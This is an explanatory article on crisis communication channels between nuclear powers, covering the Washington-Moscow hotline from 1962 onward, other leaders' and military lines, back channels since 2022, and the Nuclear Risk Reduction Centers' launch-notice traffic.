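# Crisis communication channels between nuclear powers and their decline after 2022

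## What crisis channels are and why nuclear powers built them

A crisis channel is any standing arrangement that lets rival states reach each other quickly in an emergency. The best known is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1963. Less famous but much busier channels include offices that exchange notices of missile tests day and night and telephone lines between military headquarters. A channel can also be just a trusted envoy. Nuclear-armed states have set up new channels in every decade since the 1960s. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, some channels have fallen silent, others have worked throughout, and several have come back after a gap, so whether "the hotlines are dead" depends on the line and the date.

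### October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles on Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of arms shipments to the island and called it a quarantine. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then bargained largely through letters sent via embassies.

The letter Khrushchev sent on 26 October shows how slow this was. A messenger brought it to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy's English translation bears the time 7 p.m. The text reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, according to the source note on *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). The embassy's work took a little over two of those eleven and a half hours, and sending the few pages to Washington took the rest. The letter warned that Soviet ships would soon enter the zone the US Navy was patrolling,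 so part of it was becoming out of date on the way.

It also contained an offer. Moscow would declare that its ships carried no arms to Cuba, Washington would promise not to invade, and Moscow would then have no reason to keep its military specialists on the island. The next day, before Kennedy had replied, a second letter arrived in which Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. He sent a copy of this letter, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, to the acting UN secretary-general, U Thant. Kennedy's advisers had no quick way to ask which letter stood. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, a history of the idea, Miller (2020) describes them basing decisions on speculation about Moscow's intentions.

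Kennedy and his advisers chose to answer Khrushchev's first letter, sent on 26 October. The State Department cabled the reply to Moscow at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October, and it had also given the text to the Soviet embassy and the press (*Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, 1962). Khrushchev's acceptance came by broadcast on the 28th. Kennedy replied to the broadcast, noting that the official text "has not yet reached me" (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). The White House gave that reply to reporters at 4:35 p.m., and the cable to Moscow went out at 5:03. By the end of the crisis, the two leaders' messages were reaching each other faster through the press than through diplomatic channels.

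These delays made an old proposal attractive, although the two men did reach a settlement and nobody can show that the delays brought war measurably closer. Miller recounts that advocates had been pressing for a direct line without success since at least 1958. Washington submitted a new proposal two months after the crisis, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963.

### The danger a message can remove

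The American paper that proposed the line in December 1962 was titled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". The title lists the causes of what strategists now call inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows though neither side intended it to. A pilot might stray over a border, or a test missile might go off course. One side might disperse its bombers as a precaution, and the other might mistake this for the start of an attack and respond in a way that also looks like an attack. At each step, one side believes something false that the other wants to correct, and could correct if it got through in time.

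Deliberate threats are another matter. Khrushchev put missiles on Cuba on purpose and Kennedy stopped ships on purpose, and a faster line would have undone neither decision. A line can even carry the threat. During the India-Pakistan war of 1971 the Nixon White House used the hotline to Moscow, as Henry Kissinger later wrote, "to keep up the pressure". Miller's verdict is that the hotline is one more instrument in the hands of states, which may use it to calm a crisis, to inflame one, or not at all. That sets a modest standard for judging the channels. The loss of a line matters most where two states are likely to misread each other, and least where they understand each other perfectly well and disagree. (The strategist Thomas Schelling, an early advocate, added that states need a working line to stop a war as well as to avoid one.)

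### Command, warning and alert

Misreading is so dangerous between nuclear powers because of how their nuclear command and control works. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communication links and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds a nuclear response. When a sensor picks up something, officers judge whether it is real and brief the leader, who decides how to respond. Any order then goes to the crews.

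Early warning is the first part of that chain. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take less than half that. Some of this time goes to detecting the missile, checking the warning, briefing the leader and passing on the order. The rest is the decision time, the minutes a leader has to decide before it is too late to respond, and there may be very few of them. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of launch notices, argue that the wish for risk reduction in the 1960s arose partly because long-range missiles had dramatically shortened decision time.

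The sensors can show that a missile has been launched and roughly where it is heading, but not why it was fired. In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. Alberque and colleagues count that incident among the shocks that led Washington and Moscow to seek more openness about launches. A launch notification, meaning advance notice of a test or launch, gives the other side the reason for the launch before its sensors detect the missile.

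The last concept is the alert level, which is how quickly forces could fire if ordered. The United States and Russia keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes. Other states have traditionally stored most of their warheads apart from the missiles in peacetime, which adds hours or days to a launch. Raising the alert level protects forces from a surprise attack, but it also looks like preparation for one. In October 1962, the US command in charge of bombers and missiles went to DEFCON 2, one step short of readiness for war, and observers in Moscow had to judge whether this was a precaution or a sign that the US intended to attack. A message explaining an alert can also help the other side interpret it, but only if they believe the message.

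### Four kinds of channel

The leaders' line connects heads of state or government so that they can manage a crisis that has already started. Leaders use it rarely, which is part of the design, because the recipient of a message then knows that the matter is serious. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *Hotline Agreements*, last reviewed in 2020, Washington and Moscow test their line every day, but neither government has published a full list of the occasions on which a leader used it.

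A notification centre is an office, staffed around the clock, that handles routine messages. One side sends a notice in an agreed format, and the other acknowledges it. The American and Russian centres, called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, opened in 1988. Translators and technical experts run them, well below the presidential level. The centres work to prevent false alarms, for example through a notice that arrives a day before a test.

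Military lines may connect defence ministers, chiefs of staff, or the officers of two forces operating in the same airspace, in which case they are called deconfliction lines. Calls are regular where the forces operate close together, while a quiet line may carry only a daily test. Most of these lines also help prevent crises by letting two militaries resolve a mishap before it reaches their governments. In 2014, for example, a strong river current swept an Indian border officer into Pakistani territory, and local commanders used their hotlines to arrange the officer's return (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024).

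Back channels have no fixed equipment or timetable. Governments use them during a crisis to say things they cannot say officially. On the evening of 27 October 1962, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the American missiles would leave Turkey provided Moscow kept quiet about it, which it did. The official reply sent that evening answered Khrushchev's first letter and left his second, which demanded the missiles' removal, to the back channel.

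The weakness of this method is that officials may not know whether a messenger speaks for his government. During the same crisis, the television correspondent John Scali was meeting a KGB officer, Aleksandr Feklisov, in Washington, and for decades historians assumed that the Kremlin was floating its terms through the pair. Fursenko and Naftali report that Feklisov told a Moscow conference in 1989 that historians had got this role all wrong. Scholars could not settle for 25 years whether he spoke for the Kremlin, and officials had only an evening to decide. Private telephone numbers have a similar problem. Donald Trump said in 2018 that Kim Jong Un now had a direct number for the US president, and Miller doubts such an arrangement would hold up in a real crisis.

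### Which nuclear powers have a line to each other

Nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs. Published lists show a hotline between leaders, past or present, for about ten of these pairs. The table gives the pairs that matter most here. For hotlines, it uses years on which at least two lists agree. The dates of the launch-notice agreements come from Alberque and colleagues.

| Pair | Leaders' line | Military line | Agreement on launch notices |
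|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia | 1963 | 2015 (Syria), 2022 (Ukraine) | 1988, through the notification centres |
| US–China | 1998 | 2008 | none |
| Russia–China | 1998 | 2008 | 2009 |
| Russia–France | 1966 | through NATO | none |
| Russia–Britain | 1967 | through NATO | none |
| India–Pakistan | year disputed | 1971 | 2005 |
| India–China | agreed 2010, status disputed | local border lines only | none |
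| US–India | 2015 | none listed | none |
| Russia–Israel | none listed | 2015 (Syria) | none |

The lists disagree about dates more than one would expect. Some give the year of an agreement and others the year the equipment went live, which is why the line between Washington and Beijing appears under both 1997 and 1998. A few entries look like mistakes. Walker and Facini's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022) gives 1964 for Washington–Moscow, although its own text gives 1963, and 1996 for London–Moscow, where the other lists have 1967. In other cases the compilers are counting different things. NATO's line to Russia is dated 1966, 1997 or 2003, depending on the list. Miller's 2003 entry is for a line between NATO's secretary general and the Russian defence minister, while the atlas refers to one between military commanders. Moscow and Beijing also had a link before their present one. China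 refused to use it during the border clashes of 1969, telling Moscow it was no longer "advantageous", according to Electrospaces' *Bilateral Hotlines Worldwide* (2012, updated to February 2026).

The line between the prime ministers of India and Pakistan has been variously dated to the years after 1971, 1989 and 1997. Walker and Facini add that it has started and stopped several times, so it may have no single start date.

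India and China are the hardest case to settle because sources differ on whether their leaders' line exists. Both governments agreed to it in April 2010. DNA India reported that it "finally became operational", and according to Alberque and colleagues, a joint communiqué of December 2010 welcomed its opening. But Miller described it as apparently still pending in 2020, and Alberque and colleagues describe it in 2026 as inoperative, despite fresh pledges after the two armies fought in the Galwan Valley in 2020. Most likely, the two governments announced a line in 2010 but never maintained a working one. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *India-China Bilateral Brief* (2026) covers the two countries' talks and mechanisms at length without mentioning a hotline, but an omission from a short brief is only weak evidence.

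A line between the two military headquarters has fared no better. India wanted one like its line to Pakistan, which joins the directors general of military operations, the officers who run each army's operations. China asked for at least 48 hours' notice before any call, which would make the line useless in most emergencies, as ThePrint's *India-China DGMO hotline talks hit a wall as China seeks 48-hour notice* (2017) reported. China also has no equivalent officer, and every conversation needs an interpreter, a retired Indian director general explains in Open's *The All-Weather Hotline*. The local lines along the disputed border have done better. In August 2026 the two governments agreed on two more, in the eastern and middle sectors, according to both China's Xinhua in *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point consensus* (2026) and India's The Indian Express in *India, China to advance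 boundary talks for ‘early harvest’* (2026).

Other pairs have no channel on any of the lists. No leaders' line connects the United States to North Korea, or China to Britain or France. Washington has a line to New Delhi but none to Islamabad, which Miller thinks is a mistake because American officials have repeatedly had to intervene between India and Pakistan. Even pairs with hotlines lack other safeguards. India and Pakistan have no direct link between the authorities that control their nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States and China have a leaders' line and a defence line but no agreement to warn each other of missile launches. China has also stayed out of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary scheme under which the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India have agreed to give such warnings. India and China have no launch agreement either,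 and no accord on accidental nuclear war, though each now has missiles that can reach the other's cities.

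## The leaders' line between Washington and Moscow

The line between Washington and Moscow is the oldest of the leaders' lines and the one historians know best. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts eleven known episodes in which one side or the other used it during the Cold War. Historians' knowledge of the line comes mostly from one of these, the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, because it is the only episode whose messages are easy to consult. Clerks marked those messages with the times of sending, receipt, translation and delivery to the president, so readers can follow them almost minute by minute.

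### How a message travels

The line carries text and has never been a telephone, though people often picture a red one. Each side writes in its own language, and the other side translates.

In June 1967 the White House usually produced several drafts of each American message. McGeorge Bundy, whom President Lyndon Johnson had called back to government to help run the crisis, remembered "drafts, redrafts, and more redrafts", according to the official documents reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote much of the early wording, and Johnson approved the final text. The Soviet messages bore the signature of the premier, Alexei Kosygin. Simon and Simon think the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed most of them, since it met throughout the war.

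An operator then put the text on punched paper tape and ran it through a machine that combined it with a second tape of random characters, the key. The receiving machine used a copy of the key to recover the message. This method is called a one-time pad, and nobody can break it if the key is truly random, kept secret and used only once. Each government delivered key tapes through its embassy in the other's capital. The method suited two enemies because neither had to show the other its more sensitive cipher machines.

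The enciphered text travelled by telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. If the cable failed, operators could switch to a radio circuit through Tangier, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The American terminal is in the Pentagon, and its staff call it MOLINK, short for Moscow link. In the 1960s a team there had two translators and a teletype operator, according to the U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*. The Soviet terminal was in the Communist Party's offices, across the square from the Kremlin.

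Pentagon linguists translated messages in stages. On 6 June 1967, a message from Kosygin reached the Pentagon at 6:10 p.m., and a linguist had translated it on sight by 6:12. Johnson had the message at 6:15, a rough written version followed at 6:17, and the official translation was ready at 6:38, according to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. The Pentagon sent the White House the Russian text as well as the English, so that the president's own experts could check a doubtful word. By the 1980s, if a message pointed to an imminent disaster, such as an accidental launch, the staff were to telephone the gist to the White House before finishing the translation.

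For the eight Kosygin messages with full times in the logs, between 8 and 43 minutes passed from when Moscow sent the message to when Johnson received it, with a median of about 17. Khrushchev's letter of October 1962 had taken eleven and a half hours. But with the faster exchange, a reply could go out before the official translation was ready. On 5 June Johnson's reply to Kosygin left at 8:57 a.m., and the official translation of Kosygin's message was not ready until 10:08.

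The designers first considered a telephone, but chose written messages because they feared that an outburst, a clumsy phrase or an interpreter's mistake could do harm when two leaders spoke under stress. Simon and Simon describe the teletype as a cooler medium, meant to give each side time to think about its answer. That argument has weakened a little since 1963, because leaders now talk by telephone regularly, but interpreting speech at speed is still difficult.

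Operators test the line every hour of every day, Maranzani writes on the History Channel's website. Washington sends on the even hours and Moscow on the odd ones. American operators have sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. Operators avoid anything a tired reader might take for a hint, including *Winnie the Pooh*, because its hero is a bear, a symbol of Russia. The tests have been useful, since a Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

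### From teletype to computer network

The two governments signed the original agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. Each side supplied the machines for its own alphabet, so Moscow received four American teleprinters and Washington four East German ones with Cyrillic type.

The second agreement, of 30 September 1971, added two satellite circuits, which, unlike a buried cable, could not be cut by ploughing. One ran through Intelsat, a Western-led satellite network, and the other through Soviet satellites. They did not enter service until January 1978. A companion agreement on nuclear accidents mattered more for the line's use in a crisis because it specified occasions for using it. Each side promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a nuclear weapon that could raise the risk of war.

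In July 1984 the two governments agreed to add facsimile machines, which were working by 1986. The machines could send maps and diagrams as well as text, and according to Maranzani, they were up to twelve times as fast as the teletype. The operators ran both systems until 1988, when they retired the teletype.

A computer network took over on 1 January 2008. Messages now go by secure email, while the operators use a chat window to sort out technical problems. Satellites form the main route and a fibre-optic cable the reserve, IEEE-USA InSight reports. The Pentagon official in charge, Willie Stephens, told Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* that the aim had never been the newest technology, only a permanent, quick, reliable and private link. (Whether it would outlast the first nuclear strikes is another matter, and experts have long doubted it.)

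Washington and Moscow agreed in 1990 to set up a secure voice link between their presidents alongside the text line. The voice link has shared an encrypted network with the text line since a 2008 upgrade, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin held a video call over it in December 2021. Officials may use "the hotline" to mean the text line, the voice link or the whole system, which has caused some confusion since 2022.

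### June 1967

On the morning of 5 June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt's airfields. Moscow armed Egypt and Syria, Washington was Israel's closest friend, and each superpower had reason to fear that the other would step in. Neither side had used the line in the previous three weeks, while Egypt expelled UN troops from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Simon and Simon read Moscow's silence on the line as one of several signs that the Soviet leaders were not working very hard to prevent a war. Johnson was pressing Moscow for joint action during those weeks, but by letter.

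The first message from Kosygin arrived at 7:59 a.m., Washington time. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was already on the telephone to Johnson, telling him that Kosygin was "allegedly" at the other end and wanted to know whether the president was in the room. Johnson asked what the Soviets would want next, and McNamara did not know. Nobody had used the line for a crisis before. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the American operators had asked their Soviet colleagues how to address the premier. Johnson's opening message therefore went to "Comrade Kosygin", and the Soviets wondered whether he was mocking them.

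Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty hotline messages during the six days of the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, one of them a repeat of a note from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister. On the first morning both leaders promised to work for a ceasefire. At 10:02 a.m. the next day Johnson proposed a ceasefire together with a prompt withdrawal, and Kosygin took eight hours to answer. During those hours the Soviet ambassador at the UN accepted a ceasefire with no withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow's allies than Johnson's offer. Thompson thought Washington would probably have honoured the morning's terms. Instead Johnson's advisers chose the terms that were better for Washington, and Johnson confirmed them in his evening message. Simon and Simon conclude that the line loses much of its value when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it.

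On 8 June Washington used the line as its inventors had intended. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. The Sixth Fleet, the US Navy's force in the Mediterranean, ordered armed aircraft to its defence before anyone in Washington knew who the attacker was. The Soviets could have seen these as American warplanes heading for Egypt, which was already accusing the United States of having joined the war. Johnson sent Kosygin a message at 11:17 a.m., which reached Moscow at 11:24, saying that the aircraft were coming only to investigate. An hour later Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Thompson called it a very successful use of the line and said it had made a big impression on the Russians.

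The documents show that the fleet commander had authorised his pilots to use force, "including destruction", to protect the ship, so the word "investigation" understated their orders. He had also recalled them at about 10:40, more than half an hour before the message went out. An American diplomat had telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same reassurance at 10:15. But the embassy would still have had to pass the news to Moscow, and a message from the president carried more weight there than a telephone call to a chargé d'affaires.

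Two days later Kosygin used the line to make a threat. Israel had attacked Syria on 9 June, and its troops were still advancing after the Security Council had demanded a ceasefire. The table shows the 10 June exchange, with times from the State Department's notes on the documents.

| Sent (Washington time) | From | Received | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | by Johnson, 9:05 | Israel must stop within hours or Moscow will act, "including military" |
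| 9:39 | Johnson | not logged | Israel has promised to stop and believes the firing is over |
| 9:44 | Kosygin | by Johnson, 10:05 | That is untrue; Israel is advancing towards Damascus |
| 10:58 | Johnson | not logged | Israel denies any advance; please press Syria to stop too |
| 11:31 | Kosygin | by Johnson, 11:43 | Fighting continues near Kuneitra; stay in contact |
| 11:58 | Johnson | by the Soviet terminal, 11:59 | The fighting appears to be ending |

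Kosygin's first message bluntly warned that if Israel did not stop, Moscow would make "an independent decision", and that its actions "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Thompson checked the Russian text and confirmed that it included the word "military". The CIA director, Richard Helms, told an aide the following year that he had never heard a meeting of that kind conducted in such low voices, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*. Some in the room worried that a polite reply would look like backing down, but Johnson chose a calm one.

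Johnson also sent the Sixth Fleet east. While he was briefly out of the room, McNamara asked the others whether the fleet should turn, and Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines shadowing it would tell Moscow at once. Johnson agreed when he returned, and McNamara telephoned the order. None of Johnson's messages that morning mentioned the ships, but he could expect this warning to reach Moscow through Soviet naval intelligence at about the same time as his written reassurances.

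Miller quotes McNamara's later account, in which the fleet moved close to the Syrian coast to signal determination. The written order that followed the telephone call was tamer. It called the move "precautionary only", told the ships to steam at moderate speed, and barred them from going beyond a point roughly 200 kilometres off the coast of Lebanon. It is dated 11:22 a.m., when the tension was already easing. (Atomic Archive credits the line with preventing misunderstanding of US fleet movements in 1967, which is fair for 8 June but not for 10 June.)

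The teletype caused little delay that morning. Kosygin sent his second message five minutes after Johnson's reply left Washington, and he began it by saying he had read that reply. Either the Politburo was close to the machine or Kosygin wrote this message without much help.

The line did not help settle whether the Israelis were still advancing. Kosygin relied on Damascus for information and Johnson relied on the Israelis, while Helms was trying to find a friendly embassy in Damascus whose staff could see what was happening. At 10 a.m. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach told the Israeli ambassador that Washington had passed Israel's assurances on to Moscow. They had better be true, he said, "or our credibility with the Russians would suffer". The White House calmed down after a television broadcast of the Security Council showed that Israel had accepted the UN's ceasefire arrangements.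 Bundy included this news in Johnson's 10:58 message.

The crisis probably ended because Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. The threat may have helped a little by giving Katzenbach a stronger case with the ambassador, although Rusk had sent Israel an urgent warning the night before. Johnson thought well of the line, and when he met Kosygin in New Jersey two weeks later, he praised him for starting the exchange.

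### After 1967

The record of later use is less complete, and the known messages were more often meant to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger's message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 was meant to push Moscow. Washington and Moscow used the line again in the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and he later called that message the toughest of his presidency, Miller notes. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it was the only time Carter used the line. Ronald Reagan used it several times, over Lebanon and over unrest in Poland. The Soviets had asked Washington during Carter's presidency to stop sending routine business over the line.

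### Since 2022

Biden and Putin last spoke on 12 February 2022, twelve days before the invasion of Ukraine. Biden left office almost three years later without speaking to him again. It is harder to say whether the equipment had also gone out of use, because the public evidence consists mostly of short answers from Russian officials.

In October 2024 Moscow said that emergency lines with Washington remained in place. In November, the month in which Putin approved a lower threshold for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, answered "No" to a reporter's question about the secure line between the presidents. Some news agencies reported the question as whether the line was active, and others as whether it was in use. In March 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, Peskov said that the line was in place and that the Biden administration had hardly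 used it.

These statements are consistent if one separates three things that the word "hotline" tends to blur: whether a line exists, with terminals, circuits and an agreement behind it; whether operators test it, which they can do every hour without any leader knowing; and whether leaders use it. Peskov's statement of March 2025 covers the line's existence and its use by leaders. If the question in November was whether the line was "in use", his "No" was only about leaders, and both statements fit a line that existed but that the presidents were not using. If the question was whether the line was "active", his "No" would mean that it was not working in November. That is hard to reconcile with what Moscow had said the month before, unless the line was switched off and on again within five months.

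The first reading seems much more likely, but it does not explain the hourly tests. Peskov also had a reason to blame Biden in March 2025, when Moscow was courting the new president. His phrase "hardly used" suggests that the Biden administration used the line at least once, though he did not say when.

While the leaders' line was silent, the two governments' defence chiefs still spoke from time to time, and so did their intelligence officials. But the leaders had lost the habit of talking to each other, which they still had two months before the invasion, when they held a video call.

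### Calls, envoys and spies

Trump resumed the calls within weeks of taking office. He and Putin spoke by telephone on 12 February 2025, three years to the day after Biden's last call with Putin, and repeatedly over the following months. A call has advantages over typed messages because each leader can ask what the other meant and hear the answer straight away, and there is no doubt about who is speaking.

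The old objections to voice calls still apply, however. After a call on 18 March 2025, the White House announced a halt to strikes on "energy and infrastructure", while the Kremlin's account covered only energy infrastructure, which would not protect bridges. A text exchange would have shown the gap before either side announced anything. Calls also require aides to agree a time and find interpreters, and both leaders must want to talk, which was not the case from 2022 to 2024. With a text line, one side can send a message without waiting for the other to agree.

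Trump has also relied on special envoys, above all Steve Witkoff, a property developer and old friend, who began meeting Putin in Moscow in February 2025. An envoy can spend hours on a question that a hotline message would have to cover in a page, and he can suggest ideas that his president is free to disown. That makes envoys better than the hotline for bargaining. Simon and Simon conclude from the hotline's use in 1967 that it is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis. But an envoy's message depends on his memory and his judgement of what matters, and he has to travel to deliver it.

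The intelligence services are the most durable of the substitutes. In November 2022, when American officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the CIA director, William Burns, met Russia's foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, in Ankara. The White House said that Burns was there to spell out the consequences of nuclear use, not to negotiate over Ukraine. The two presidents were not speaking at the time, and this channel lets governments talk without either leader appearing to have given way. Spy chiefs are also used to secrecy and can usually reach their president the same day.

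In August 2026 Burns's successor, John Ratcliffe, made the first known visit to Moscow by a CIA director since Burns's in November 2021. The public learned of it from flight-tracking data. Eruygur (2026), in *Russian intelligence chief confirms meeting with CIA director during Moscow visit*, traces a US Air Force transport from Maryland to Latvia, where it waited two days, and then to Moscow on 25 August. Eruygur cites an Axios report that Washington had asked Ukraine to suspend its strikes until the delegation had left. Ratcliffe met Naryshkin but not Putin, and officials briefed Putin afterwards.

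What he went to say is still in dispute. Hürriyet Daily News' *CIA chief’s Moscow trip puts NATO concerns in focus* cites reports by The Wall Street Journal and CBS News that he had warned Moscow against attacking a NATO member. Trump denied it and called the trip "standard business". The Kremlin dismissed the reports as "scare stories", and Naryshkin told state media that there was "nothing special" about the meeting, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Spy Chief Says Meeting With CIA Director Was ‘Nothing Special’* (2026). Both governments may be telling the truth, or they may have agreed to play down a serious warning. The secrecy that makes the channel useful to them also prevents outsiders, including other NATO members, from knowing which is true.

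Delivering a warning also does not guarantee that it will work. Burns went to Moscow in November 2021 to warn against invading Ukraine, and Russia invaded three months later. The channel is also slow. Ratcliffe's aircraft landed in Moscow two days after it had reached Latvia from the United States. That is fast enough for a warning about the coming months, but it would be useless for explaining a missile already in flight. The two presidents would still need the text line for that, with operators on duty at both ends.

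## Notification centres and the exchange of launch notices

Since the late 1980s most messages between Washington and Moscow have gone through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers rather than the leaders' line, and hardly any of them concerned an emergency. A typical message reported that a missile had moved between bases or that a test launch was due in the next few days. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) gives a detailed history of these offices. Rose Gottemoeller led the American team that negotiated New START, the treaty that accounted for most of the messages, so she is not a neutral judge of the system. The figures, however, come from Jody Daniel, who directed the American centre when the paper was being written.

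### A smaller job than the senators wanted

The idea for the centres came from a working group set up by US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. In 1983 the group proposed centres that would watch day and night for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Their staff would also have kept in touch during a nuclear terrorism scare and discussed each side's forces and doctrine.

Events that autumn strengthened the case for the proposal. On 1 September the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. On 26 September the Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the alarm up. In November Soviet officials misread a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer 83, as possible preparation for a real strike, and Moscow raised the readiness of its forces.

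Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at Geneva in 1985 to start expert talks on the centres, and the two governments signed an agreement on 15 September 1987. The agreement gave the centres much less to do than the senators had wanted, limiting them almost entirely to passing on messages that other treaties required. According to CIA reports on the talks, American delegates proposed several roles for the centres, including notice of military exercises, but Soviet delegates insisted on nuclear matters only. This counts against the suspicion of some American commentators that the Reagan administration had shrunk the idea to keep Congress out of its negotiations.

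The centres' narrow remit has probably helped them to last, because a government gains little by walking out of an office that forwards notices. Talks about doctrine need officials with political authority, and a government can walk out of them to show its anger. Washington broke off its strategic talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and Moscow declared them closed in 2026.

### How a notice travels

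The American centre belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the Ministry of Defence. The American watch officers work around the clock, translating each incoming message immediately, sending it to the agencies that need it, and transmitting outgoing messages to Russia and more than 50 other partners under 13 agreements. These agreements also cover conventional forces, chemical weapons and cyber incidents, and in 2021 Washington renamed its office the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The staff test the line to Moscow every two hours, which requires a person to be present at the other end.

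Most messages follow a fixed format. The negotiators of an agreement decide which notices it requires, what each one must contain and how early it must arrive, so a watch officer only has to fill in the blanks.

Washington and Moscow signed an agreement on launch notices in May 1988. Each side must notify the other through its centre at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, as a retired Russian colonel explains in Gazeta.Ru's *Военный эксперт допустил, что США предупреждали Украину об ударе «Орешиком»* (2026). The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. In the other capital, staff translate the notice and forward it to the officers who run the warning system. When a satellite detects a rocket engine in the launch area during those days,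 the officers can track the missile by radar and check that it is heading for the stated impact area.

A notice cannot prove that a launch is harmless, because a state planning an attack could send one too. But it makes the officers' job much easier, because they have to judge whether a missile is departing from its declared path rather than explain an unexpected launch.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov call such notices "in essence preauthorized". The two governments committed to sending them when they signed the agreement, so a duty officer can send each one without a senior official deciding whether to contact the other side. A hotline message in 1967, by contrast, needed the president's approval.

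The difference between a leader's phone call and a launch notice matters most when relations are bad. A leader who telephones an enemy in wartime may look weak, and the call becomes news. Launch notices are routine and carry no political meaning, so a government can keep sending them while it refuses to discuss anything else, and stopping them takes a political decision.

### An alert explained and a rocket unexplained

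The centres can also carry messages outside their standard formats. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, two levels below maximum readiness, and needed to tell Moscow why. The military link from the Pentagon was down, so the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, sent a message through the centre giving the new alert level and adding, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush that day, and offered help.

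The episode shows the value of a spare route, because the State Department still had a working line to Moscow just after the Pentagon was hit. It is weaker evidence that the message prevented anything. Officials in Moscow could see on television why American forces were on alert, and relations between the two governments were fairly good at the time.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Norway's northern coast. They had notified the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance, as they usually did, but for reasons nobody has established, the notice never reached the Ministry of Defence. Staff of the warning system saw a rocket they knew nothing about. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases", the portable terminals that connect them to the nuclear forces. Gottemoeller and Zhukov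 rank this among the closest calls on record. Some specialists in Russian nuclear forces think the danger was smaller, partly because Moscow had no reason to expect an attack that winter.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have reached the warning staff if Norway had been sending such notices to the Russian centre. This is plausible, since the centre belongs to the Ministry of Defence, but not certain, because someone in that ministry would still have had to pass the notice on, and a missed handover was the problem in 1995. The better argument is that a desk that forwards several notices a day is less likely to lose one than a foreign ministry that occasionally receives a letter about a research rocket.

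### The traffic from 2017 to 2022

The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. By its tenth anniversary it had sent and received 15,000 under nearly 20 agreements. New START alone later produced more than 25,000, most of them about changes in long-range forces, such as the movement of a missile or bomber.

The table uses Daniel's data, which cover the American centre's traffic with all its partners. The totals exclude notices about cyber incidents, of which the centre sent and received only 26 in the six years.

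| Year | New START notices sent | New START notices received | All notices sent | New START share of notices sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,172 | 1,035 | 1,482 | 79% |
| 2018 | 1,479 | 941 | 1,776 | 83% |
| 2019 | 1,514 | 854 | 1,833 | 83% |
| 2020 | 1,295 | 825 | 1,551 | 83% |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 677 | 1,223 | 84% |
| 2022 | 1,182 | 891 | 1,519 | 78% |

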